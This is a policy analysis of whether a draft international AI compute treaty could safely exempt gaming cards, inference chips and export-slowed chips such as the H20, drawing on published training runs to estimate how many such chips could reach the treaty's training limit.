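This history is weaker evidence for an exemption than it seems, because Chinese companies had little reason to build with gaming cards while they could get H100s and nothing limited how many AI chips they could hold. Under a ceiling, every smuggled H100 and every Huawei chip that inspectors found would count against the country's allowance, but exempt gaming cards would not. Demand for the cards could then rise even in a country with its own strong chip industry.

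### Refitted cards in a data centre

Gaming cards are poorly suited to servers. The 5090D V2 that Воробьев tested measures 33 by 14 centimetres, takes up three slots, draws up to 576 watts and needs noisy cooling. Chinese workshops therefore rebuild such cards with more memory and a blower, a slimmer cooler that pushes hot air out of the back of the machine. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* reports that restricted cards have reached China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that most will probably be used for AI.

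The best figures on the trade date from late 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* relays a Financial Times report on a factory that converted about 1,000 cards in November 2023 and 4,000 in December. Its managers named public enterprises and small AI laboratories as the main customers, because these had not stocked up on data-centre chips before the October rule. The Financial Times doubted that Nvidia's slower version for China would be powerful enough to train large language models. The trade has since continued, and Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) covers visits to independent Chinese repair shops that salvage processors from dead boards and modify them by hand.

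The rebuilt cards have driver, support and size problems. Nvidia's driver licence prohibits the use of many gaming cards in data centres, so an operator can expect little support and perhaps no warranty. The licence could deter a company that fears being sued, but it would probably not deter a government that is already breaking a treaty. Grunewald judged all three problems manageable with substantial engineering effort, after which the cards' main drawbacks would be lower speed and memory bandwidth.

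A graphics card's memory is a problem only when the training job doesn't fit in it. *Asuka-FM* (2026) trained an image generator on a single RTX 4090 for about $49 and compared that card with an A40, an older data-centre GPU with twice the memory. The job needed only about 15 gigabytes, so the A40's extra memory didn't help, and the RTX 4090 ran almost twice as fast. A large language model, by contrast, needs far more memory than any single card has, so the operator must divide it among many.

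The links between cards then matter, because the RTX 5090 has no NVLink and exchanges data through the server's ordinary slot. That slot carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, and an H100's NVLink connections carry about seven times as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends H100 or B200 servers with NVLink for training models of 70 billion weights or more, because developers usually split each layer of a big model across several chips, which must exchange partial results within every layer.

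Operators can instead divide the model by layers. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and an operator puts two layers on each of 40 cards. The weights, gradients and Adam's averages take up 14 gigabytes per card, which leaves 18 for intermediate results. Each card passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line. If the model represents a token by 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, a passage of 2,048 tokens produces about 34 megabytes at each handover. The card's slot can move that in half a millisecond, and a 25-gigabit-per-second link between servers takes about 11 milliseconds. Each card spends about a tenth of a second on its arithmetic for the passage, at the speed that gaming cards have reached in practice. Slow links therefore do not rule out this method, although it loses some efficiency because cards sit idle while the line fills and empties.

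### How many cards a large run would take

A team mainly from Tsinghua University in Beijing has trained a language model from scratch on a cluster of gaming cards (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Puro-2B*). The team used 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and then 96 for another week. The model has two billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the team's tests, it scores close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The computing cost less than $6,900 at rental prices. The team chose the gaming card because it gave them more training for their money.

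Their figures show how many such cards would reach 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's limit on a training run, in 90 days. At six operations per weight for each token, training their model took:

6 × 2 billion weights × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations

The run used 22,514 card-hours, or about 81 million card-seconds. Each card therefore averaged about 207 trillion operations per second. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the card's peak is about 420 trillion, so utilisation was about 49 per cent. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds:

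10^24 ÷ (207 trillion × 7.8 million) ≈ 620 cards

At the team's rental price of about 31 cents per card-hour, the run would cost around $410,000. The table compares this with other hardware.

| Chip | Speed in training (trillion operations per second) | Utilisation | Chips for 10^24 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 8-bit | 207 (from *Puro-2B*) | 49% | about 620 |
| RTX 4090 | 84 (measured in *Asuka-FM*) | 51% | about 1,530 |
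| H100, 16-bit | 396 (assumed) | 40% | about 325 |
| H100, 8-bit | 970 (assumed) | 49% | about 130 |

The estimate of 620 is probably optimistic. Each card in *Puro-2B* processed about 73 million tokens an hour in the stage with 24 cards, but only 58 million in the stage with 96. The team changed other settings between the stages, so the larger cluster may not explain all of this one-fifth drop. If every further quadrupling of the cluster reduced each card's speed by another fifth, the run would need about 960 cards. The run would also have to train a much larger model to make good use of the computation, and *Puro-2B* did not test how well gaming cards train a model that has to be spread over 40 of them.

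Even 960 cards is a small number. The factory that the Financial Times described converted four times as many in December 2023, although they were slower. By peak 16-bit speed, 960 RTX 5090s equal about 200 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of a national ceiling of 100,000. Counting gaming cards would therefore not prevent a training run of that size.

The exemption matters more for runs near the ceiling. A country with 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To double that, it would need about 190,000 exempt RTX 5090s at the efficiency of *Puro-2B*, and more if efficiency fell with size. Grunewald thought a determined buyer could collect a number in that range. Nobody has shown that so many gaming cards can work together on one model, but buying them would cost less than buying H100s, and they would not count toward the ceiling.

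TPP overstates what such cards can contribute. *Asuka-FM*'s utilisation figure implies a peak of about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090 in training, which corresponds to a TPP of about 2,640. The export rules place the card above 4,800 because they count its fastest mode, but Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they accumulate sums in 32 bits. A ceiling that used the export formula without adjustment would count the RTX 4090 at roughly twice its value for ordinary training.

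### Cards scattered across homes

Gaming cards in private homes pose a different problem, because their owners' internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a server. Developers have made progress in training over such connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reported that start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about ten billion weights on GPUs on different continents. The start-ups mainly wanted to show that this was possible and had not yet tried to get the best performance.

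Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest run of this kind. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half of the draft agreement's limit. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differed in their data and training methods.

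The method has participants communicate rarely and send little data. Each one trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then reports how the weights have changed. It sends only 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saves what it left out to add to the next report. This makes the message more than 146 times smaller, but it still works out to about two gigabytes, which a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second could send in 13 minutes.

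But a home computer could not have taken part. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, with 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, to hold and train a whole copy of the model. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with ten billion weights, used up to 112 H100s. These projects did without fast links between data centres but still used data-centre chips.

An RTX 5090 can hold the weights, gradients and averages of a model with at most four billion weights, and fewer in practice. Many homes could train a model of that size together, and adding more would speed up the work but not make room for a bigger model. To train the 70-billion-weight model, 40 households would have to form the assembly line described above, and each handover of 34 megabytes would take 13 seconds at 20 megabits per second. Each card needs only a tenth of a second for its share of the arithmetic, so it would be idle more than 99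 per cent of the time. Better compression would help, but it would have to shrink the data more than a hundredfold to keep the cards busy.

People have pooled home hardware on a large scale before. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold and had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. But each volunteer's computer can work on its own piece of a simulation without waiting for the others every few seconds. So the project shows that a government or company could recruit enough machines, but not that those machines could train one large model.

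These difficulties are why Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that delays and lack of memory make small chips far less useful than their raw speed suggests. He says the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though it used data-centre chips. If he means *Covenant-72B*, his figure implies that a frontier run takes about 5 × 10^26 operations.

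The estimate is reassuring about phones and laptops in private hands, but it does not apply to gaming cards that somebody has collected. Five per cent of even one billion devices is 50 million, whereas about 300,000 RTX 5090s in data centres would perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at the efficiency of *Puro-2B*. An exemption that relies on Plan A's figure would therefore have to end when the cards leave people's homes. A single site with 300,000 cards should be easy to notice, since the cards alone would draw more than 170 megawatts if each used as much power as the one Воробьев tested.

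Smaller sites would be harder to find. A room with 40 RTX 5090s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, exactly the most that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities, and only about half of the permitted speed. It could hold a full copy of the 70-billion-weight model. At the efficiency of *Puro-2B*, it would train about as fast as one *Covenant-72B* participant's eight B200s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Sixteen such rooms, connected by ordinary internet links, would have enough cards for the run of 10^24 operations if the slower links did not reduce efficiency, and a few more rooms might make up for the loss. The draft forbids using small clusters this way, but each room would draw only about 23 kilowatts, and inspectors would have little to look for except the purchase of the cards.

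## Training on chips sold for inference or slowed for export

Developers in China have used chips that were not Nvidia's best to train language models with well over 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's limit. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who have published many of the details. If a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can test the model, but they cannot tell from the weights which chips it was trained on. Companies also rarely write papers about failed runs, so the published cases show that such training is possible but not how often it works.

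### Slow links: the H800

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

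Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, roughly 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips ran at an even smaller share of their limit.

DeepSeek put the cost of the whole run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so a government that wanted to repeat the result would need chip time for experiments as well as for the final run.

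The slow links were a serious problem because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts (the groups of weights it uses) and back again. Without a remedy, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers made several changes:

- They wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip sends the results for one piece of text while it calculates on another. It hides most of the communication.
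- They allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers. The links between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second and those inside a server 160, so a token crossed to each server once and then used the faster links.
- They set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data, which left fewer for arithmetic.
- They used 8-bit numbers for much of the data that the chips exchanged, as well as for most of the arithmetic.

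When doing 8-bit arithmetic, the H800 kept running sums to only about 14 bits, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. The engineers therefore moved partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In smaller trial runs, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports no matching run on H100s, so exactly how much the H800's slower links between chips slowed training is unknown. But the H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and good software recovered much of the speed lost to the slower links. Treaty negotiators would therefore have little reason to count the H800 at less than full weight.

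### Slower arithmetic: Ant Group's mixed fleet

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, could not get enough fast chips and needed its existing ones for serving customers. The Ling Team's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how Ant trained Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator, labeled A to E. The model has 290 billion weights and uses 28.8 billion for each token. Training it on nine trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

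Ant gives each device's speed, memory and what it considers a fair hourly cost. The last column divides that cost by the speed.

| Device | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Cost per hour (yuan) | Yuan per hour for 1,000 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 18.9 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 37.5 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 32.1 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
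| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 38.4 |

Device D's specifications match those of the H100 and H800, and device C's match those of the A100. Device E is almost certainly the H20, which has the same memory and a speed of 148.

Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20 per cent. If every device reached the same share of its peak, only device A would be cheaper than D, so most of the saving probably came from A. At Ant's prices, 5.08 million yuan buys about 726,000 hours on device A, while the same work takes 231,000 hours on D. A run on A would therefore need more than three times as many chips as a run on D to finish in the same time.

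The saving also depends heavily on the price of device D. Ant's price of 27.5 yuan an hour is nearly twice the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for the H800. At DeepSeek's price, device D would have been about a third cheaper than the slower hardware. Ant's figures therefore show that slower chips can be a sensible choice when fast ones are scarce, as they would be under a stock ceiling.

The finished models scored nearly the same. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the version labelled device A scored 82.3 per cent and the one labelled device D scored 82.5. The largest gap was on a mathematics competition, where the device A version did better, but the gap amounts to only two of the test's 30 questions.

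Most of the difficulty came from moving work between kinds of chip. Some devices lacked operations that mixture-of-experts models need, or ran them differently. Tiny rounding differences built up over a long run until they changed the outcome. The team also saw sudden jumps in training error and had to build a system that detected faults and restarted the run from a saved copy.

Ant let groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their results, so that slow chips would not hold up fast ones. Groups could combine results after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so a fast group completed more steps in each round. Ant calculates that the method could make training up to 66 per cent faster than the standard approach on a large cluster.

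Ant's next generation of models, Ling 2.0, relied on newer hardware. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Ant trained all of them, including one with a trillion weights, in 8-bit numbers, which devices A, B and C do not support. Ant measured performance on 2,016 Nvidia GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20, so the paper leaves unclear whether Ant used a slowed chip. The move to newer hardware suggests that the savings on older devices were not enough to keep Ant on them for its largest model.

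### Unfamiliar software: Huawei's Ascend

Huawei designed its Ascend chips for training as well as inference. They are slower than Nvidia's best chips and have less mature software, so a country might ask for them to count for less toward a limit. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's own Pangu Team, reports a training run on 8,192 Ascend chips. The model has 135 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, ten times the draft agreement's limit and three times the DeepSeek-V3 run.

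Huawei's account of the cluster gives each chip's memory as 64 gigabytes but doesn't give its speed. Ant's device A has the same amount of memory. If the Ascend chips were also as fast as device A, the run would have taken about 80 days.

The chips' speed rose from 43 per cent of their peak to more than 52 per cent after the team rewrote much of the software. For example, the team combined arithmetic with communication so that chips did not have to finish one before starting the other. This is higher than DeepSeek's 35 per cent, but it does not show that the Ascend is a more efficient chip than the H800, because Pangu Ultra has no experts and so its chips do not have to send tokens to one another to reach them.

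The run also shows why a large number of chips is hard to keep busy. The team divided the model's layers into eight stages, like the assembly line of gaming cards described earlier, and sent the text through in small portions called micro-batches. The time lost while the line fills and empties depends on the number of stages and micro-batches:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + micro-batches)

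The cluster held 128 copies of the model, each spread over 64 chips. A step used 2,048 passages of text, so each copy processed 16. With eight stages, the idle share was 7 ÷ 23, or about 30 per cent. Using more passages per step would reduce it, but the model learns less per token when steps are too large. The team instead gave each chip six smaller, separate pieces of the model, which lowered the idle share to 6.8 per cent.

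Nobody outside Huawei appears to have confirmed these figures. Huawei sells the chips, so it had a commercial interest in a good result, and according to its paper the model is available only to its customers. The operation count and the claimed utilisation are at least consistent with each other if the run took a few months. Pangu Ultra is therefore reasonable evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model, but weaker evidence of how efficiently they do it.

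### A chip sold for inference: Inferentia2

The evidence for training on Amazon's inference chip, Inferentia2, is independent but small in scale. Rand (2023) trained a small image classifier on both Inferentia2 and the first Trainium, which share the same cores and software. Trainium was faster, but among the smallest servers, Inferentia2 did about 39 per cent more training per dollar. These results come from *Deep Studying Coaching on AWS Inferentia*, a machine-reworded copy of a blog post.

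A year later Rand, in *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, tuned a similar job on a single Inferentia2 chip. Switching to 16-bit numbers raised the speed from 252 pictures per second to 395, sending pictures to the chip ten batches at a time raised it to 1,027, and better compiler settings raised it to 1,093. Using 8-bit numbers slowed the job down. The standard version of the model he used has about 86 million weights and treats each picture as 197 tokens, so the final speed works out at about 111 trillion operations per second, or 58 per cent of the chip's peak.

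Scher and Thiergart cite the earlier test as a reason to think people could repurpose some inference chips for training. The test shows that Inferentia2 can calculate gradients and adjust weights, so the chip is not limited to inference. But the test used random pictures and a model about a thousand times smaller than the large models discussed here. Rand also warned that some models that train on Trainium might fail to train on Inferentia2. In 2023, Amazon's software could not train convolutional networks, an older type of image model, on either chip.

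The network is the main difference between inference and training servers at large scale. AWS lists its biggest Inferentia2 server with 12 chips, 384 gigabytes of memory and a network connection of 100 gigabits per second. A comparable training server has a connection 16 times as fast, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available*.

A rough calculation suggests the slower connection would not prevent a large run. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 1,700 Inferentia2 chips in 141 servers would perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. Two servers have enough memory to train the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example. If each step covered as much text as in Pangu Ultra's main phase, every pair of servers would calculate for about 28 seconds per step. Each server would also have to send at least 70 gigabytes of gradients per step, which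 takes about 6 seconds and could partly overlap with the calculation. Nobody seems to have published such a run, and the software might not support it without a lot of work.

### Evidence of training on the H20

Proof of training matters most for the H20, because Nvidia slowed its arithmetic so much and sold so many. IFP argued in April 2025 that Tencent had probably trained a large model on H20s. A public code repository for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, and IFP cites an outside analysis that reached the same conclusion.

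However, the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pre-training. Tencent could have pre-trained the model on other chips. IFP also makes an indirect argument from training time. Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. US rules on supercomputers would have allowed at most about 2,700 H20s in one cluster, which would have needed between four and nine months for the run. IFP considered it more likely that Tencent had a bigger cluster. But this argument assumes that Tencent used H20s for the whole run, which is the point in doubt. IFP presents training on H20s as established in its summary, but only as likely in its appendix.

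IFP also writes that DeepSeek trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 largely on H800s and H20s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions only H800s for V3.

Ant's device E is better evidence. *Every FLOP Counts* lists it among the hardware used to pre-train Ling-Plus, and its specifications closely match the H20's. If device E is the H20, at least one company has used H20s to pre-train a model that took more than 10^24 operations, although Ant does not disclose how much of the training ran on them. Ant listed the devices in order of availability and put E last, so its share may have been small.

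None of this evidence includes a measured training speed for a large cluster of H20s, but there is little technical reason to expect training on such a cluster to fail. The H20 is closely related to the H100, runs the same Nvidia software and has the same fast links within a server.

### What 10,000 H20s could do

Suppose that a country has 10,000 H20s and that they reach 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak:

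10,000 × 148 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 5.9 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (5.9 × 10^17) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 20 days

At half that utilisation, the run would take 39 days. The country would need about 1,500 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation to finish in 20 days. The 10,000 H20s could also match the DeepSeek-V3 run in about 64 days, ten days longer than DeepSeek took.

Using more chips can make up for slower ones, because adding groups of chips that work on different text shortens the training run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Amazon's largest cluster has roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100, and that Anthropic's Claude models train and run on it.

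The extra chips bring extra costs:

| | 10,000 H20s | 1,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the chips | about $115 million | $37 million to $45 million |
| Servers with eight chips each | 1,250 | 188 |
| Rated power of the chips | 4 megawatts | about 1 megawatt |
| Idle share with Pangu Ultra's arrangement | about 8% | about 1% |
| Average time between chip failures, if each chip lasts five years | 4.4 hours | 29 hours |

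Electricity is a minor expense. The H20s would use about 1,400 megawatt-hours more during the run, which would cost about $140,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra power matters more for inspection, because a site that draws four megawatts is easier to notice than one that draws one megawatt.

Failures are more troublesome, because a single broken chip can stop the whole run until engineers replace it and reload a saved copy of the model. If each stoppage lasted 15 minutes, the H20 cluster would lose about 6 per cent of its time and the H100 cluster about 1 per cent. Links between chips are less of a problem than one might expect from the number of servers, because each H20 produces results more slowly than an H100 but can send them just as fast within a server. It therefore spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

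Altogether, the H20 cluster would lose perhaps a tenth more of its time, and its chips would also cost more. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the 10,000 H20s would use 1.5 per cent of the allowance if they counted by TPP and nothing if they were exempt.

A larger exempt stock would matter much more. If all of the roughly one million H20s in China in early 2025 could train one model at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, close to the size of the frontier run implied by Alexander's figures. No published run has used close to a million chips, so the actual total would probably be lower.

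### Reinforcement learning on two kinds of chip

A developer can also combine the two kinds of chip in reinforcement learning, using inference-oriented chips to generate the trial answers (rollouts) and others to update the weights. How much this saves depends on how much of the work is generating rollouts.

Reinforcement learning added little to the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. All of its post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 chip-hours out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek also trained V3 on examples from one of its R1 models, and the 5,000 may not include the chip-hours used to generate them.

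IFP considered inference critical to developing newer models but gave no measured share for rollouts. It cited a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026, and an estimate by Jensen Huang that inference accounted for 40 per cent of Nvidia chip use in early 2024. Both figures cover inference in general, most of it presumably for customers, so neither measures how much of reinforcement learning consists of rollouts.

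An estimate is possible from the arithmetic. At two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it, rollouts account for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every token. But decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic circuits idle. Suppose that H100s reach 40 per cent of their peak during updates and 5 per cent during rollouts. The chip time for each token is then proportional to:

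updates: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

rollouts: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

Rollouts would take 40 ÷ 55, or about 73 per cent, of the chip time. The share would rise if the developer trained on only some of the answers, and fall if the chips generated answers in larger batches.

With 1,000 H100s, a developer would therefore assign about 727 to rollouts and 273 to updates. Since memory bandwidth limits rollouts in this example, about 610 H20s could do the work of the 727 H100s just as fast. The developer's counted stock would fall from 1,000 H100-equivalents to about 364 if the H20s were counted by TPP, and to 273 if they were exempt. An H20 generates answers faster than an H100 only while rollouts use less than about 15 per cent of the H100's peak computing speed. Above that level, the H100 is faster.

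The two groups of chips do not need a fast network between them. After each update, the developer has to send the new weights to the rollout chips. For the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, that is 70 gigabytes, which takes about 22 seconds over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. The rollout chips send back their answers as text, which takes up little space. If they keep working with slightly outdated weights while the new ones arrive, the delay slows training only slightly. The Pangu Team built its reinforcement learning software for Ascend chips to tolerate such delays, although it did not publish the details or how it divided the work.

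An inspector who saw only the rollout chips would find a data centre that runs a model but never calculates gradients. The inspector could not tell it apart from a chatbot service without knowing where the model's answers go.

### Chips with and without a training record

The published cases support different degrees of confidence:

| Chip | Largest documented training | Who reported it | Chips needed to match one H100's peak |
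|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 operations | The developer | 1, with slower links |
| Ascend | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 operations | The chipmaker | About 2.7, if it has the speed of Ant's device A |
| H20 | Probably part of Ling-Plus, 1.6 × 10^24 operations in total | The developer, without naming the chip | 6.7 |
| Inferentia2 | A small image classifier | An outside engineer, with public code | 5.2 |
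| Groq LPU, Qualcomm AI200 | None found | – | Not meaningful without a test |

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classifies both Groq's LPU and Qualcomm's AI200 as inference chips, but they would face different obstacles in training. A single AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights, gradients and averages for the 70-billion-weight model. The memory is a cheap type common in phones, and it is usually slower than an accelerator's. Qualcomm has not disclosed the card's arithmetic speed, so a treaty body would have to measure it to calculate the card's TPP.

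The LPU is hard to train on because each chip has so little memory on the processor itself. Keeping weights in that memory does not rule out training, since the same survey classes Cerebras's WSE-3, which also works this way, as a training chip. But the WSE-3 is a single processor the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of such memory, as much as 88 of the latest LPUs.

Testing whether the LPU can train models would not take many chips. A model with two billion weights, the size that the Tsinghua team trained on gaming cards, needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and averages. Thirty-two LPUs, an eighth of a rack, could hold that much, and a few more would leave room for intermediate results. If skilled engineers with full access to the chip's compiler could not train such a model at a useful speed, that would be the first real evidence that a chip sold for inference can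 be used only for inference.

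## Hardware made unable to train

An exemption would be safer if it depended on what a chip cannot do, whatever its maker calls it. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, included a rule of this kind. The treaty capped each side's combined number of heavy bombers and long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union also had 31 tanker aircraft with the same airframe as one of its bombers. To keep them out of the count, it had to give them "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that they could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission.

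The usual example is a tanker without bomb-bay doors. Each side checked the other's aircraft from a distance, mainly by satellite, and the treaty let them cooperate to make the differences easier to see. A feature that only identified an aircraft was weaker evidence of what it could carry. The United States later added a curved fairing to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet analysts could identify them, but the fairing did not affect what the aircraft could carry. A product name on a graphics card likewise identifies the card without limiting what it can do. A safe exemption would need something closer to the tanker's missing doors, which limit how the aircraft can be used.

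A chip could be unable to train because of its own circuits, slow links to other hardware, or a second processor that guards it.

### Circuits that run only one way

During inference, a chip passes text through a model's layers from first to last and can discard most intermediate results along the way. During training, it keeps those results, works back from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradients, and then changes the weights. A chip whose circuits fixed the order of operations from first layer to last could not work backward to calculate the gradients. Scher and Thiergart think some existing inference chips may already be of little use for training for this reason.

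They rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and expect development to take one to four years. They also warn that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training fairly easily, as the test on Amazon's Inferentia2 suggests. Future chips would therefore have to be deliberately designed to train badly, which makers have had no commercial reason to do. In a more detailed discussion, Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of two years or more before mass production, and acknowledge that the task may prove "effectively impossible".

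One difficulty is that the backward pass used in training relies on the same kind of arithmetic as the forward pass. Going back through a layer mostly means multiplying by the transpose of the same weight matrix. A chip that lets its owner load any weights and choose what to multiply next can already do much of the backward pass. The order of operations would have to be fixed in the circuits, because an order set by a compiler, as in Groq's LPU, can be changed by writing another compiler.

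Scher and Thiergart expect a capable government to look for ways around even a fixed order. It could run the missing operations on other chips. The forward pass takes two of the six operations per weight for each token, so exempt chips could do at most a third of the arithmetic, and a party's counted chips could then support a training run 1.5 times as large. The government could also approximate the gradients by running the model forward with slightly different weights and comparing the errors. This would be far less efficient than a backward pass, because each comparison gives a single number and a backward pass gives a gradient for every weight.

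Inefficiency alone does not justify an unlimited exemption. If a chip with an H100's nominal speed were a hundred times less efficient at training, a million of them would still match 10,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. The exempt chips would have to be almost useless for training, or the treaty would have to limit their number.

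Such chips could still generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, because they could load new weights after other hardware had updated the model. A more extreme design would prevent this by storing one model's weights permanently in the circuits. The chip could not run an updated model, so it could not be used in the training loop after the first update, although it could still generate training data for another model. Its owner would have to buy new hardware for each new model.

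Less drastic designs would also have drawbacks. Hospitals and companies that fine-tune a model on their own records would need chips that count toward the limit to do so, and a chip built around one type of model might be useless for the type that replaces it.

Inspectors would face a problem that SALT II's analysts did not. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one does not clear another. Inspectors can reliably image simpler, older chips, but those are much slower. They could instead watch advanced chips being designed and made, but that would expose trade secrets that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their governments,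 guard closely.

The comparison with aircraft also fails because of the number of AI chips and how quickly they could be converted. The two superpowers together had fewer than a thousand heavy bombers, whereas there are millions of AI chips. Fitting a tanker with a bomb bay requires work in a workshop, but a chip maker could hide a training mode in a chip and switch it on with software.

Random sampling would help somewhat, because secret training chips are useful only in quantity. If one exempt chip in ten could secretly train, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would still have to recognise it, and a trial run would not reveal a locked mode. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether taking a chip apart layer by layer would recover its full design.

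### Links that carry text but not training updates

Ordinary chips can also become unfit for a large training run if their links to the outside are slow enough. Scher and Thiergart work out the rates for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the pre-training on groups of 128 H100s, each with its own copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart call such a group a pod. At every training step, which lasted about 6.2 seconds, each pod had to send out a 16-bit gradient for every weight and receive the average of all the pods' gradients:

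405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction

Inference needs far less. Meta reported that 16 chips could read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 chips would read about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes, or 85 kilobytes, per second

The gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the text. Answers need about 17 kilobytes per second, less than prompts, because the model generates text more slowly than it processes it.

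This gap narrows with training methods that communicate less. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which cuts the rate to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest limiting each pod to 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second in each direction. The table shows how much each kind of traffic would slow down if communication became the bottleneck.

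| Traffic in or out of a pod | Rate needed | Slowdown at 125 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second | about 1,000,000 times |
| Updates 100 times less often | 1.3 gigabytes per second | about 10,000 times |
| Updates also compressed 100 times | 13.1 megabytes per second | about 100 times |
| Text for inference | 85 kilobytes per second | none |

In 2024, the evidence for these savings came from models with about a billion weights and from fine-tuning. The Covenant-72B run has since cut traffic by a factor of roughly 4,400 on a model with 72 billion weights, so a 10,000-fold saving no longer looks like a remote worst case. Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably compress text to less than one bit per token, which would reduce the 85 kilobytes per second to about 5.

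Splitting the model's layers between pods, as in the assembly line of gaming cards, would not avoid the limit either. If the model represents each token by 5,000 16-bit numbers, which is low for a huge model, the link could carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even if better methods raised that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

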